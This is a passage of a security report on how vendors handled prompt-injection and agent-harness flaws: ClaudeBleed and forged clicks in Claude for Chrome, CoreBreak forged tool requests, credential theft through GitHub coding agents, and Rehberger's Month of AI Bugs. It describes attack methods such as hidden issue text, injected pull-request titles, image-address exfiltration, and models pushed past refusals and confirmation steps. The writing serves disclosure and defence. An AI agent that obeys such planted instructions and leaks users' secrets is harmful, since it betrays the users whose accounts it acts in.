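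In its scoring of EchoLeak, Microsoft also declared an official fix available, but neither Goldman nor the paper names anyone who retested the fix. Aim had decided to hold its research until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw, so it was presumably satisfied by June. In its statement to Goldman, Microsoft used more cautious wording than "fixed", saying it had updated its products "to mitigate this issue" and was adding further defences.

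## Claude for Chrome and AWS AgentCore, where reading the code settled the question

Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is Anthropic's browser extension. It lets Claude models read pages, click and type in the user's logged-in accounts. The models run on Anthropic's servers, much as Copilot runs on Microsoft's, but each user installs a copy of the extension, so anyone can unpack a released version and read its code. In 2026 this let outsiders check Anthropic's repairs without estimating how often an attack worked.

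### ClaudeBleed and the fix that Anthropic had merged

Anthropic's website, claude.ai, can send messages to the Claude for Chrome extension, for example to start a practice task for a new user. In April 2026 LayerX found that the extension accepted these messages from any script running on claude.ai, without checking whose script it was. Other browser extensions can also run scripts on web pages, so a malicious one could run a script on claude.ai and give Claude instructions as if they came from Anthropic's site. The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed.

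LayerX demonstrated it with an extension that requested no permissions. Through Claude, the extension shared a Google Drive file with an outsider and copied code from a private GitHub repository. It also summarised the user's last five emails, emailed the summary out and deleted the sent message. The attacking script could not read the panel where Claude works, so LayerX judged success by effects such as sent mail and shared files.

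LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April against version 1.0.69. Anthropic replied the next day that the report duplicated an earlier one, and that "a fix that removes the affected message handler has been merged" and would ship in an upcoming release. The message handler is the code that receives the messages. Developers merge a fix by adding it to the shared code from which they build releases, so a merged fix may not have reached any user yet.

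Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, still contained the handler. Anthropic had instead added an approval step in which the panel asked the user before Claude opened or acted on a page. This is a real obstacle, because another extension cannot click inside that panel. But LayerX found that the original attack still worked if the user had switched Claude from "Ask before acting", the default, to "Act without asking". LayerX also found a way to open a second panel that behaved as if the user had chosen "Act without asking", whatever the actual setting.

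Anthropic has not explained why the release differed from its reply. LayerX says Anthropic promised a fix in the next version, but in the reply LayerX quotes, Anthropic promised it only in "an upcoming extension release" and may have meant a later one. The reply described Anthropic's internal code, and LayerX had to examine version 1.0.70 to learn what users had received.

### Manifold's forged click

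Anthropic restricted the extension again in May, so that scripts on claude.ai could no longer give Claude their own instructions and could only start one of nine fixed tasks. Three are practice exercises, three operate the DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow websites, and three use the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. The Hacker News, a security news site, called this list "a real improvement".

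On 21 May Manifold Security reported two remaining issues in version 1.0.72. The first was in how the extension starts a task, which it does when it detects a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether each click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check the mark. Another extension's script could therefore forge the click and start any of the nine tasks. Manifold tried this and logged the extension acting on a click that the browser had marked as a script's.

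The second issue was that a setting in the panel's own web address could switch off all permission checks. The panel applied the setting without asking the user and showed a warning only after the unrestricted session had started. Manifold found no way for an outsider to set this address, so another bug would have to expose it first. LayerX had got into a similar mode from outside in version 1.0.70, so Anthropic had presumably closed that route but left the setting in place.

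Anthropic acknowledged both reports within a day and later closed them. On 7 July Manifold compared the newest version, 1.0.80, with the one it had reported and found that the code for both issues was byte-for-byte identical after eight releases. The Hacker News then downloaded its own copy of 1.0.80, searched all 90 script files and found both issues still there.

### Why nobody needed to count runs

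Brave's clean result on Comet could have been luck, because the harm depended on how a language model responded to the planted comment. In Claude for Chrome, the extension's code handles the forged click before Claude receives anything, and because the code never checks who clicked, it will accept a forged click every time. Manifold got the same result with the panel set to Opus, Sonnet or Fable, three of Anthropic's models. One successful run, together with the missing check in the code, is enough to establish the flaw.

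The byte-for-byte match shows only that Anthropic had not changed those pieces of code. Anthropic could have blocked forged clicks somewhere else, such as in the code that opens the panel. The search by The Hacker News makes that unlikely, and it came from someone other than the reporter. Anthropic could also have changed something on its servers, which no search of the extension would reveal. But Manifold also tested both issues on version 1.0.80 and found that they still worked, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*.

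A fix for the forged click would be just as easy to confirm. Manifold proposed adding one line that rejects any click the browser has marked as coming from a script. A tester could look for that line in the new version, forge a click to check that nothing happens, and then click the button by hand to check that the task still starts. The manual click is needed because a button that had stopped working altogether would also ignore the forged one.

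Reading the code can't show what Claude does once a task has started. In LayerX's April tests, Claude consistently refused some actions, such as sharing a company's Drive files with outsiders, until LayerX altered what Claude saw on the page. Repeated prompting also got Claude past its own requests for confirmation. LayerX doesn't say how many attempts either method took. This part of an attack depends on the model, and measuring it takes repeated runs.

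It is also unclear how much an attacker gains from the forged click alone. One of the nine tasks has Claude find promotional mail in Gmail and click the unsubscribe links, which is a nuisance if the user didn't ask for it. To steal mail, an attacker would have to tell Claude where to send it, and a fixed task gives them no way to do that. A planted email might supply that instruction when Claude reads the inbox, but this would be an ordinary indirect prompt injection on top of the forged click, and it could fail on some runs.

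In the default mode, the user must also approve the task in a box in the panel. Nobody can tell from the code how many people would click "approve" on an unexpected request from an assistant they trust. Manifold rated the forged click's severity 7.7 out of 10 with the approval box and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode, so users who turn that mode off while they wait for a fix get some protection.

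### What "resolved" meant

The table sets Anthropic's statements about its repairs beside what outsiders found in the released code.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's reply or status | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Has merged a fix that removes the ClaudeBleed message handler | Version 1.0.70 kept the handler and added an approval step |
| After 21 May | Closes the forged-click report because the ClaudeBleed report, still open "pending a complete fix", covers it | Version 1.0.80 still accepted forged clicks |
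| After 21 May | Closes the panel-address report as "informative" | Version 1.0.80 still applied the setting |
| Before 9 June | Marks the internal report that was to cover the forged click as resolved | The click-handling code in 1.0.80 matched that in 1.0.72 |

Anthropic had reasonable grounds for closing both reports. The forged click and ClaudeBleed have the same cause: the extension mistakes a script on claude.ai for the user or for Anthropic's own site. Fixing that would close both routes and probably others, so it makes sense to track them together. Anthropic argued that only the extension sets the panel address, for tasks the user has already asked Claude to run unattended, and Manifold agreed that outsiders had no direct way to reach it. A weakness that nobody can currently exploit is hard to call a vulnerability under the CVE Program's definition, though removing the setting would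 still be sensible.

However, after Anthropic closed Manifold's report on the forged click, the finding's status depended on an internal report that Manifold did not control. Anthropic then marked that internal report as resolved while the forged click still worked.

"Resolved" could have meant that a complete fix was awaiting release, that Anthropic considered the list of nine tasks to be the fix, or that it had decided the remaining risk didn't justify further work. The Hacker News concluded that outsiders could not tell whether a fix was still coming. Each release that left the code unchanged made the first explanation less likely. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) misleadingly reported that Anthropic had closed both of Manifold's reports "as resolved", although Anthropic had closed one as covered elsewhere and the other as informative.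 The article did say that the repair was incomplete.

By 14 July Anthropic had not responded publicly to Manifold's findings, and The Hacker News found no CVE or advisory for either issue. No later fix or statement is on record for them. The extension came out of beta in late August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). In September, Borah's *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (2026) mentioned "two clean patch cycles in 2026", but that is too vague to count as evidence that Anthropic fixed these two issues.

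The underlying problem turned up again in another Anthropic product. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how an extension that could control claude.ai could run commands on a user's computer through Claude Desktop. That attack used a feature called Dispatch, which Anthropic was retiring, so it doesn't show whether the forged click still works. Someone would need to unpack the current version of Claude for Chrome and try the click to find out.

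### CoreBreak, where the attacker skips the model

At Black Hat in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented CoreBreak, a group of flaws they had found in software for building and running agents. The software came from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers. The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings and checked some of the code.

In the CoreBreak flaws, the harness did not check that a tool request had come from the model, or that its approval was genuine. An attacker could forge the request or the approval. In several cases the tool ran without the model running at all, so safety training, standing instructions and filters on the model's output made no difference.

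The attacker needed different access for each product. For AWS, the attacker had to be logged in to the service already. For Google, they had to be able to alter an agent's session history. For Vercel, they needed malicious code already running in the agent's sandbox, a closed-off area meant to contain it. Outsiders can also check different things for each product.

| Product | Repair | How an outsider can check it |
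|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore harness, a hosted service | Server-side change by 31 July 2026 | Send a forged tool request and see whether the service rejects it |
| Strands for Python, open-source code from AWS | None as of 5 August; AWS documented the behaviour | Read the public code |
| Google's Agent Development Kit for Python | Version 2.5.0, 16 July | Compare the old and new versions |
| Two Vercel packages for running coding agents | New versions of both, 10 July | Compare the old and new versions |

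For the products that developers install, the code was more reliable than the CVE records. Google fixed two related flaws in version 2.5.0, but its CVE covers only the one that affected the default configuration. Of the CVE records for Vercel's two packages, one names the wrong package in its description, and the other lists a fixed version that its own text contradicts. The Hacker News used Vercel's advisories to work out which versions were safe and confirmed the release dates in the public package registry.

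AWS's fix is harder to check because outsiders cannot read the service's code. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the service now rejects forged requests before they reach the part that runs tools, and the issue "has been fully addressed in the AWS-managed service". AWS published a CVE even though customers did not need to take any action, whereas Microsoft declined to publish one for Korman's audit-log flaw. AWS also stated that the service was vulnerable before 31 July, so customers can at least tell when they were exposed.

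The fix is still only AWS's claim, because AWS thanks Ingber and Ivgi for their help but doesn't name anyone who retested it. The fix also has no version number, which seems to cause problems for software that tracks vulnerabilities. TridentStack's *CVE-2026-18830* contains AWS's statement that it has addressed the issue, followed by a notice that no published remediation has been found.

Customers can test the service themselves. *CoreBreak*, a post on the independent blog trackr.live, suggests sending a harmless forged request for a tool that doesn't exist, saving the service's reply, and checking the trace (a record of each step the agent took) to confirm that the service did not try to run a tool. A tool that doesn't exist can't run on a vulnerable service either, so the reply needs to show that the service rejected the forged request rather than failed to find the tool. Requesting a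 real but harmless tool would be a clearer test.

A tester could also mistake an empty trace for proof that no tool ran. Customers have to turn on a setting in their AWS account before any traces appear, and according to trackr.live they often forget, because no error appears when it is off. To rule this out, the tester can first make an ordinary request that uses a tool and check that it shows up in the trace.

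### The same shortcut in the open-source code

AWS also publishes Strands, a free kit for building agents, and Ingber and Ivgi say that the AgentCore harness is built on it. The Python version of Strands contains a comparable shortcut. If the latest message in a conversation contains a tool request, the kit runs the tool without calling the model. The Hacker News found this code still in the main public copy of Strands on 5 August, five days after AWS says it fixed its hosted service, so that fix did not cover Strands.

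The Strands developers added the shortcut on purpose, and the Strands Agents release notes list it as a new feature. It lets an agent that stopped partway through a task resume with a tool request the model has already made. This is safe unless the application lets a stranger write messages in the history. Reading the code therefore shows that the shortcut exists, but whether an attacker can use it depends on the application built around it.

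In April 2026 somebody proposed removing the shortcut and warned that outsiders' tool requests could reach it. The proposal was closed without adoption on 19 June, six weeks before AWS repaired the hosted service. According to Ingber and Ivgi, AWS told them the behaviour was the customer's responsibility and changed the documentation instead of the code. Microsoft had handled the fifth of Datadog's missing log events similarly.

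AWS's position is consistent, because in the hosted service AWS receives outside requests and has to check them, whereas developers who use Strands write that part themselves. Developers who host their own agent code on AgentCore Runtime, a separate part of AgentCore, are also responsible for these checks, as trackr.live points out, so even "AgentCore is fixed" would be too broad. But developers can only take on that responsibility if they know about it, and few would guess that a message can run a tool by itself. Strands also has narrower code, just above the shortcut, that resumes an interrupted agent from a request the agent stored itself. That makes the broader shortcut harder to justify, though some applications may rely on it.

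AWS does issue CVEs for other Strands code. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) and *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) cover flaws in a companion package of ready-made tools. The shortcut therefore probably has no CVE because AWS considers it intended behaviour, rather than because of a policy of excluding open-source code.

Strands Agents' documentation, *Trusted Message History*, advises developers to build the message history only from their own application's data. Developers who must accept messages from outside should keep removing tool requests from the end of the history until the last message contains none, because deleting one message can expose another request behind it. A developer who removed only the last message would pass a test with one forged request but remain vulnerable to a variant with two. Zenity found the same kind of gap in Perplexity's first block on local files.

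The latest check on record was on 5 August. Strands Agents' *Changelog* lists releases up to 23 November 2026 across the project's products, and any Python release after that check could have removed the shortcut. Developers who depend on Strands can see whether it remains by reading the code in their installed version, but they would also need to check whether their own application accepts tool requests from outside.

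## Coding agents on GitHub, from "could not reproduce" to patch after patch

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. On most public projects, anyone with an account can file an issue (a note about a bug or a wanted feature) or open a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Project owners can use a service called GitHub Actions to run programs automatically whenever an issue or pull request arrives. Some of these programs are agents that review the change or sort the issue.

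The agent needs credentials, which GitHub calls secrets, such as a key for the model it uses and a token that lets it write to the project. It therefore has access to secrets while it reads text written by strangers, and a stranger can often start the agent just by filing an issue.

### One technique, three vendors

Security engineer Aonan Guan first tested Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's agent for finding security problems in pull requests. The software copied each pull request's title straight into the model's instructions. Guan wrote a title that made Claude run a harmless command and post the output as a review finding. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to get similar results from Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. In April, Guan (2026) described all three attacks in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential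 Theft*.

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Anthropic asked whether the same technique could steal something more sensitive, such as a GitHub token or Anthropic's own API key. Guan showed that it could, and in November Anthropic paid him $100 and raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. The question was sensible, because running a harmless command proves that a stranger can run commands but not what they could steal. The small increase suggests that Anthropic had already assumed such theft was possible when it set the first score.

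Anthropic blocked only the command Guan had used to list the secrets, and said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that another ordinary command gets the same information. A retest with his original title would probably have passed despite this gap.

Anthropic also warned in its documentation that people should use the action only on pull requests they trust, and advised owners to require approval before it runs on outsiders' work. Requiring approval lets a maintainer spot a malicious title first, but it also makes the action less useful to public projects, where strangers' pull requests most need a security review.

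In Google's case, the attack made Gemini post its own API key in a public comment. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* described the sum as undisclosed. Guan doesn't say what Google changed in response.

### How GitHub came to reopen a report it could not reproduce

Copilot Agent was a harder target because GitHub had built in three protections against credential theft. The software removed secrets from the environment where the agent's commands ran, scanned the agent's work for tokens before publishing it, and blocked most outside network addresses. Guan got past all three. He hid the instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only an innocent request. Copilot then published the tokens in a pull request.

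GitHub closed the report as "informative", calling the problem a known issue with no significant security risk and saying its staff "were unable to reproduce" it. These reasons are somewhat at odds. GitHub may have known about the general weakness and still failed to get past its own defences with Guan's steps, but in that case the failed attempt was no reason to doubt him.

Guan replied with code from GitHub's released Copilot software, which he had reverse-engineered. It included the function that removes secrets and the list of names the function looks for. The code showed that GitHub had meant to keep those secrets from the agent's commands, so stealing them defeated a deliberate protection. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026.

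Guan's account doesn't show that GitHub ever reproduced the theft or declared a fix. In its final reply, GitHub still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure further. Even so, the code seems to have changed GitHub's mind about whether the report mattered. The account is one-sided, since GitHub did not answer Lyons's questions.

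### What can differ between the reporter's set-up and the vendor's

In the replies Guan quotes, GitHub's staff don't say what they tried, although CERT/CC advises analysts to tell the reporter this. Outsiders can therefore only list possible reasons why the staff couldn't reproduce the vulnerability.

| What differs | How a working attack can appear to fail |
|---|---|
| Workflow settings | By default, GitHub withholds secrets from runs that start with a pull request from someone else's copy of the project. An analyst testing this way finds nothing to steal, but some owners have changed the setting. |
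| Permissions | The owner may require approval for outsiders or limit the agent's tools, so the agent never starts or can't run the command. |
| Agent version | The analyst may test a newer release with a protection that the reporter's version lacked. |
| Model | A different model may ignore the planted text, and so may the same model on another run. |
| Where the analyst looks | The secrets may end up in a log or a file while the analyst watches the comments. |

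A vendor that tests the default workflow setting can correctly say the attack fails, and the reporter may also be right that it works on real projects that use a different setting.

That setting probably doesn't explain GitHub's result, because a maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot and no outside pull request is involved. Copilot also runs on GitHub's machines, so the analyst couldn't have installed the wrong version, though GitHub could have changed the service after Guan's test. The model may have ignored the hidden text in the analyst's test. The analyst may also have missed a successful theft, because the tokens came out in a form that GitHub's scanner didn't recognise.

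### What users on an old version never hear

When Guan published, none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE or issued a public advisory for his findings. He told Lyons that he knew some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version". A project owner pins an action by naming an exact version in the workflow, which then keeps running that version even after the vendor releases a new one. Careful owners often do this so that a hijacked release can't run in their project automatically.

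The Next Web notes that without a CVE or an advisory, vulnerability scanners and security teams have nothing to flag or track. Users pinned to an old version of Claude Code Security Review lack the block on one command, but that matters little because Guan could name a way around it. The warning about untrusted pull requests matters more because it applies to both old and new versions, and owners who set up the action before Anthropic added the warning have little reason to reread the documentation.

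Copilot Agent is different because GitHub hosts it, so users can't keep running an old version. But they still missed a useful warning. Guan advises them to check issues they have already assigned to Copilot for hidden text, which few would think to do without being told about the attack.

None of the vendors explained to Lyons why they had published nothing. Anthropic's and GitHub's replies to Guan suggest that both saw the problem as a limit of the design, while no reason from Google is on record. A design limit is an understandable reason not to promise a fix, but a weak reason not to tell users, since a CVE doesn't require a fix. Anthropic also rated the problem 9.4, which makes it hard to argue that it was too minor to announce.

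### Three rounds against Claude Code Action

Elad Meged is a founding engineer at Novee Security, where he builds agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. He tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own projects with the default settings. Witts (2026) observes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that this meant the vendors couldn't blame a user's configuration. Testing this way also removed most of the differences in the table above.

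Meged's longest series of reports was about Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inside GitHub Actions. He presented the series at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Anthropic patched the agent three times in about three months, according to notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*. The table draws on the same notes.

| Round | How secrets could get out | What Anthropic changed | What Meged used next |
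|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pre-approved command could start another program, and 23 safety checks missed it | Removed most commands and put the rest on an approved list | Some commands that only read files still ran without approval |
| 2 | One of these commands could read files outside the project, and the agent published the results in a run summary | Closed that way out | The agent could still read the files |
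| 3 | The agent could visit certain websites without asking, and an outsider could work out the secret from the visits | Fixed the website approval in Claude Code 2.1.163 | No further round reported |

Meged says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* that "the patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved". Each patch closed the hole he had reported, and the attacks became harder to detect with each round.

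As with Perplexity's first block on local files, a retest that only replayed the original attack after the first patch would have passed while another path stayed open. Repeating that attack would never have tested the file-reading commands. The next attacker can also study the patch before choosing a path, as Meged did.

The second round shows that the result of a retest depends on what counts as a pass. Meged first reported only that the agent could read files outside the project. Anthropic replied that this fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand, but that it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged then found one, and Anthropic blocked that method without changing what the agent could read. A retest that only looked for the secret in the run summary would have passed, even though the agent could still read the secret. Checking for that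 access too would have made the retest fail and identified the part of the attack that Meged reused in the third round.

Anthropic's choice was defensible, since a coding agent has to read files and a vendor can reasonably focus on what leaves the machine. But this works only if the vendor knows every way data can leave, and few people would have thought of a record of website visits as one.

### Repairing the path or checking again

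Meged argues that the patches treated each attack as a separate bug when the attacks had a common cause. The harness decides early that a command is "read-only" or a website is "approved", and later parts of the software rely on that label without checking whether it still makes sense. A read-only command is harmless until its output goes to a public page. Patching the attack path means correcting the list of commands, but Meged would have the harness check again just before the output is used, in this case before it is published.

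This would probably have stopped the second attack, whichever command had read the file, and could have stopped the third. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) traces the third flaw to the approval of a whole website, including pages that an attacker could create, so a check on the individual page would have caught the difference. But developers would still have to find every place where the software uses the agent's output, because an attacker could exploit any they missed. This kind of fix should stop more variants than a corrected list would, but it also needs testing with more than the original attack.

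Guan more bluntly advises giving an agent only the tools and secrets its job requires. An agent can't leak a secret it never has. Some jobs do require a secret, though, because an agent that writes to a project needs permission to do so.

In one of OpenAI's workflows, an agent that read issues filed by strangers shared a folder with a second agent that held a GitHub token. The first agent could leave instructions in the folder that the second would follow. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, OpenAI fixed this by splitting the work into two jobs with separate copies of the project and adding further restrictions. A tester can check the separation by having the first job write a harmless file and seeing whether it reaches the second.

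Meged also criticises paying a bounty for each bypass, because every payment implies that the vendor considers the matter closed. He adds that Anthropic treated him well and was right to pay. His employer sells testing, so it gains if customers distrust a single retest. But other teams kept finding ways into the same action. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported one in January 2026, and Anthropic patched it within four days, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. In June, Microsoft (2026) described another case, in which the action could expose secrets when it read untrusted content.

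Another report concerned version 1.0.185, and Anthropic rated its severity 7.5 (high). CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* explains that when a maintainer approves a run, the action is supposed to ignore text added after the approval. A user with fewer rights could move that cutoff so that later text reached the agent.

CodeAnt AI's reproduction of this flaw didn't depend on the model's variable output. It fed the action's code fixed replies in place of GitHub's and examined the final text prepared for the model. The late text appeared after the cutoff had moved, but not when the cutoff was left alone or when the lower-ranking user triggered an unrelated event. Three runs produced identical text. In a second test, of what the agent could then do to the project, CodeAnt used fake credentials and kept all model traffic on its own machine, so a stand-in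 presumably answered in Claude's place. Anthropic's engineers could repeat the tests and expect exactly the same results, but the tests don't measure how often a real Claude model would obey the late text.

### Two fixes that users can look up

Anthropic did publish an advisory for Meged's third round. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* dates it to 13 June 2026, and the CVE record followed ten days later. The record lists Claude Code versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 as affected, so someone pinned to an old version can check whether it has the flaw. OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, rates the flaw's severity at 6.0. Guan's report was rated 9.4 and got no CVE, so severity alone can't explain which reports Anthropic publishes. Anthropic may have published this one because it had a definite fix in a numbered release.

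Google's advisory for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, is more detailed. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the text, which Google published in April with a severity score of 10.0. The advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it trusted configuration files in the project folder, even if they came from a stranger's pull request. In the mode that automatically approves every tool request, it also ignored the owner's detailed list of permitted commands.

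| Software | Affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | All versions before 0.39.1 | 0.39.1 |
| Gemini CLI, preview release | 0.40.0-preview.2 | 0.40.0-preview.3 |
| The GitHub Action that runs Gemini CLI | All versions before 0.1.22 | 0.1.22 |

The flaw had no CVE when The Hacker News (2026) reported it. The lack of a CVE matters less here than it did for Guan's findings, because a scanner that uses GitHub's advisories can compare these version numbers with the ones in a project. A scanner that checks only CVEs would still miss the flaw. The action normally fetches the newest Gemini CLI automatically, so the advisory has a separate instruction for owners who have specified a version, which is to upgrade and review their settings.

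Outsiders can test both repairs on the old and new versions. The configuration flaw took effect before the agent's sandbox started, so a tester can place a harmless configuration file in the folder and see whether the software loads it. To test the list of commands, they can request a harmless command that isn't on it. The advisory doesn't list anyone who ran such a test after the fix.

Meged praises Google for acknowledging a problem wider than one bug by calling its repair an "Update to the Trust Model". He also described a weakness in his talk that the advisory doesn't mention. Google had removed the secrets from the program that ran the agent's commands, but left them in the program that started it, where those commands could still reach them. Guan had found the same arrangement in Copilot. Enforcing the list of permitted commands helps if the owner keeps the list short, but the advisory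 doesn't say whether Google also moved the secrets.

The fix can break existing workflows. Unattended runs no longer load a project's settings until the owner marks the folder as trusted. According to the advisory, some workflows may also fail silently because the software now enforces the list of commands. A retest should therefore include an ordinary issue as well as the attack.

Google tells owners to set the same "trusted" option whether their project handles trusted or untrusted text. Those who accept strangers' text are supposed to follow Google's security guidance first, but an owner in a hurry could skip it and switch the option on to get the workflow running again. That would restore the trust in strangers' files that the patch had removed. A scanner would still report nothing wrong, because the project would be running a fixed version of Gemini CLI.

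## Reports published without a confirmed fix

Most vendors in the earlier cases answered the reporter and changed something. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, also dealt with companies that did neither. In August 2025 he published the Month of AI Bugs, a series on coding agents and assistants. Its closing post, *Wrap Up*, on his blog Embrace The Red, lists 29 entries.

### Eleven fixes, one refusal and ten silences

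The table covers 22 of the 29 posts. It leaves out three on Google's coding agent Jules, three on other agents, and the final post, which demonstrates an AI virus.

| Vendor's response | Posts | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Made a fix | 11 | Amp (3), Amazon Q Developer (3), AWS Kiro, Claude Code, Anthropic's Filesystem server, Cursor, GitHub Copilot |
| Rejected the report | 1 | ChatGPT Codex |
| Gave no answer about a fix before publication | 10 | Windsurf (4), Devin (3), OpenHands (2), ChatGPT |

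Rehberger reports eight of the fixes. An AWS bulletin reports two more, and a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev reports the one for Claude Code.

The ten cases of vendor silence involve only four companies. Cognition, which makes Devin, promises on its page *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025) to acknowledge reports, and it did acknowledge Rehberger's. According to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Cognition then did not answer his questions for more than 120 days.

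Halfway through the series, Willison (2025) suggested in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had mostly left flaws open where a fix would make the tool much less useful. That may explain the flaws left open in Devin, whose users want it to run commands and browse freely, but it doesn't explain the image flaw that Devin, OpenHands, Windsurf and Amp shared. All four displayed images from any website in the chat, so a planted instruction could make the tool put a secret into an image's address, and the secret would be sent out when the software fetched the image. Sourcegraph, which makes Amp, fixed this soon after Rehberger reported it on 14 June, according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*. Few users would miss images from unknown websites, so the difference probably lay in how the companies handled reports.

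"Fix" in the table mostly means a declared fix. Rehberger reports eight repairs but doesn't describe rerunning an exploit after any of them. This matters in the case of the code editor Cursor, which could leak data through images inside diagrams. According to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, the company resolved this within a week and released the repair in version 1.3 on 29 July. In October, GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) recorded the same kind of leak in versions 1.6 and below. The first repair may have missed a path, or a later release may have reopened it, but users who had upgraded to 1.3 were still exposed.

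### Amazon Q Developer, where the reporter read the repair

The most thoroughly checked fix in the series is for Amazon Q Developer, an AWS coding assistant that works inside the VS Code editor. It can run commands on the developer's computer and normally requires approval first. Rehberger noticed that a network-testing command ran without approval. He found in the extension's code that AWS had classed some commands as read-only and exempted them from approval. One of these commands searches for files but can also start other programs. He hid instructions in a source file and asked the assistant to explain the file, and it launched the calculator app. Meged's first attack on Claude Code Action exploited the same kind of flaw.

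Rehberger reported the flaw on 4 July 2025, and AWS released a fix on 17 July. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, he says he looked at the code changes and, as far as he could tell, AWS now required approval for the search command. This is good evidence of a fix for that command because, as with the forged click in Claude for Chrome, the result doesn't depend on the model.

Checking only that command would have missed part of the problem. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) shows that the 17 July release covered three commands, but two network commands ran without approval until another release on 29 July. One of those two had first caught Rehberger's attention.

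AWS asked Rehberger to delay publication for about four weeks so that it could assign a CVE. It then declined to assign one, saying that the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger found this explanation unclear, and his demonstration needed only a malicious file in a project the developer had opened. AWS published the fixed version numbers on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks after the first fix.

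The same bulletin covers Kiro, AWS's code editor with a built-in agent, and lists version 0.1.42 as both affected and fixed. With the fix, Kiro requires approval only in "Supervised" mode, so a tester using "Autopilot" mode could reasonably record the attack as still working.

### OpenHands, published without a fix

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent from All Hands AI. Rehberger used the image flaw to steal a GitHub access token from it. The model refused some of his early attempts, and the software masked the token in its output, but he got past both and found the token in his server's log.

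| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 March | Rehberger reports the flaw privately through the project's GitHub page |
| 20 March | He follows up and gets no response |
| 30 March | He opens a public ticket saying nobody is triaging security reports, and the project confirms that someone will look |
| 31 March | He leaves the flaw out of a conference talk because there is no fix |
| 18 June | He points out that more than 90 days have passed and gets no reply |
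| 10 July | He tells All Hands AI that he will publish in August |
| 9 August | He publishes, and a response arrives the same day |

The public ticket was a useful intermediate step because it showed users that the project had a problem handling reports but didn't describe the flaw. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* doesn't say what the 9 August response contained.

Five days later, Brennan (2025) set out the OpenHands view of such attacks in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*. He calls the model's refusals "a soft block, not a hard one", which matches Rehberger's experience. He also lists protections, such as restricting which websites the agent's sandbox can reach, and promises more. He doesn't mention the image flaw or announce a fix for it.

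Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* points out that the sandbox doesn't prevent the image leak, because the user's own computer fetches the image. Network rules that apply only inside the sandbox presumably wouldn't prevent it either. A customer who followed Brennan's advice could easily think, mistakenly, that the flaw was covered.

### What became of the unfixed flaws

Later evidence about the open cases is indirect because none of it comes from retesting Rehberger's exploits. His ChatGPT attack sent data out through a website on OpenAI's list of safe addresses. He had reported holes in that list in October 2024. Before publishing, he noticed changes in how OpenAI checked addresses, but the company didn't answer his questions about them. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that other researchers had got past the check through Bing, another approved site. OpenAI may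 have closed Rehberger's route by then, but approving whole sites was still unsafe.

Adversa AI's undated profile, *Devin Agent Security Risks*, says Devin still acts without approval for each action by default. The attack may therefore still be possible, but the profile doesn't show that it works. Google's Antigravity editor derives from Windsurf and may have inherited its weakness. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports a data leak through a tool with the same name as one Rehberger had exploited in Windsurf, though Windsurf may have fixed its own copy since. A security team should treat the status of all these flaws as unknown and act as if they were unfixed.

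### What a disclosure deadline does

A disclosure deadline is the date on which the reporter will publish whether or not a fix exists. Reporters commonly allow 90 days from the first report. The deadline stops a vendor from delaying publication forever by never finishing the fix, and it gives users a chance to protect themselves. The deadline is a convention, so the reporter can extend it, as Zenity did for Perplexity, or let it pass without publishing. According to The Next Web, the security company VulnCheck counted more than 150 flaws found by Anthropic in other people's software that were past the deadline in Anthropic's own policy, with no update published.

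When a 90-day disclosure deadline expires, nobody may know whether a hosted agent still has the flaw. The reporter should rerun the exploit just before publishing and state the date and number of runs. A report that calls the flaw unfixed only because the vendor has said nothing could be months out of date.

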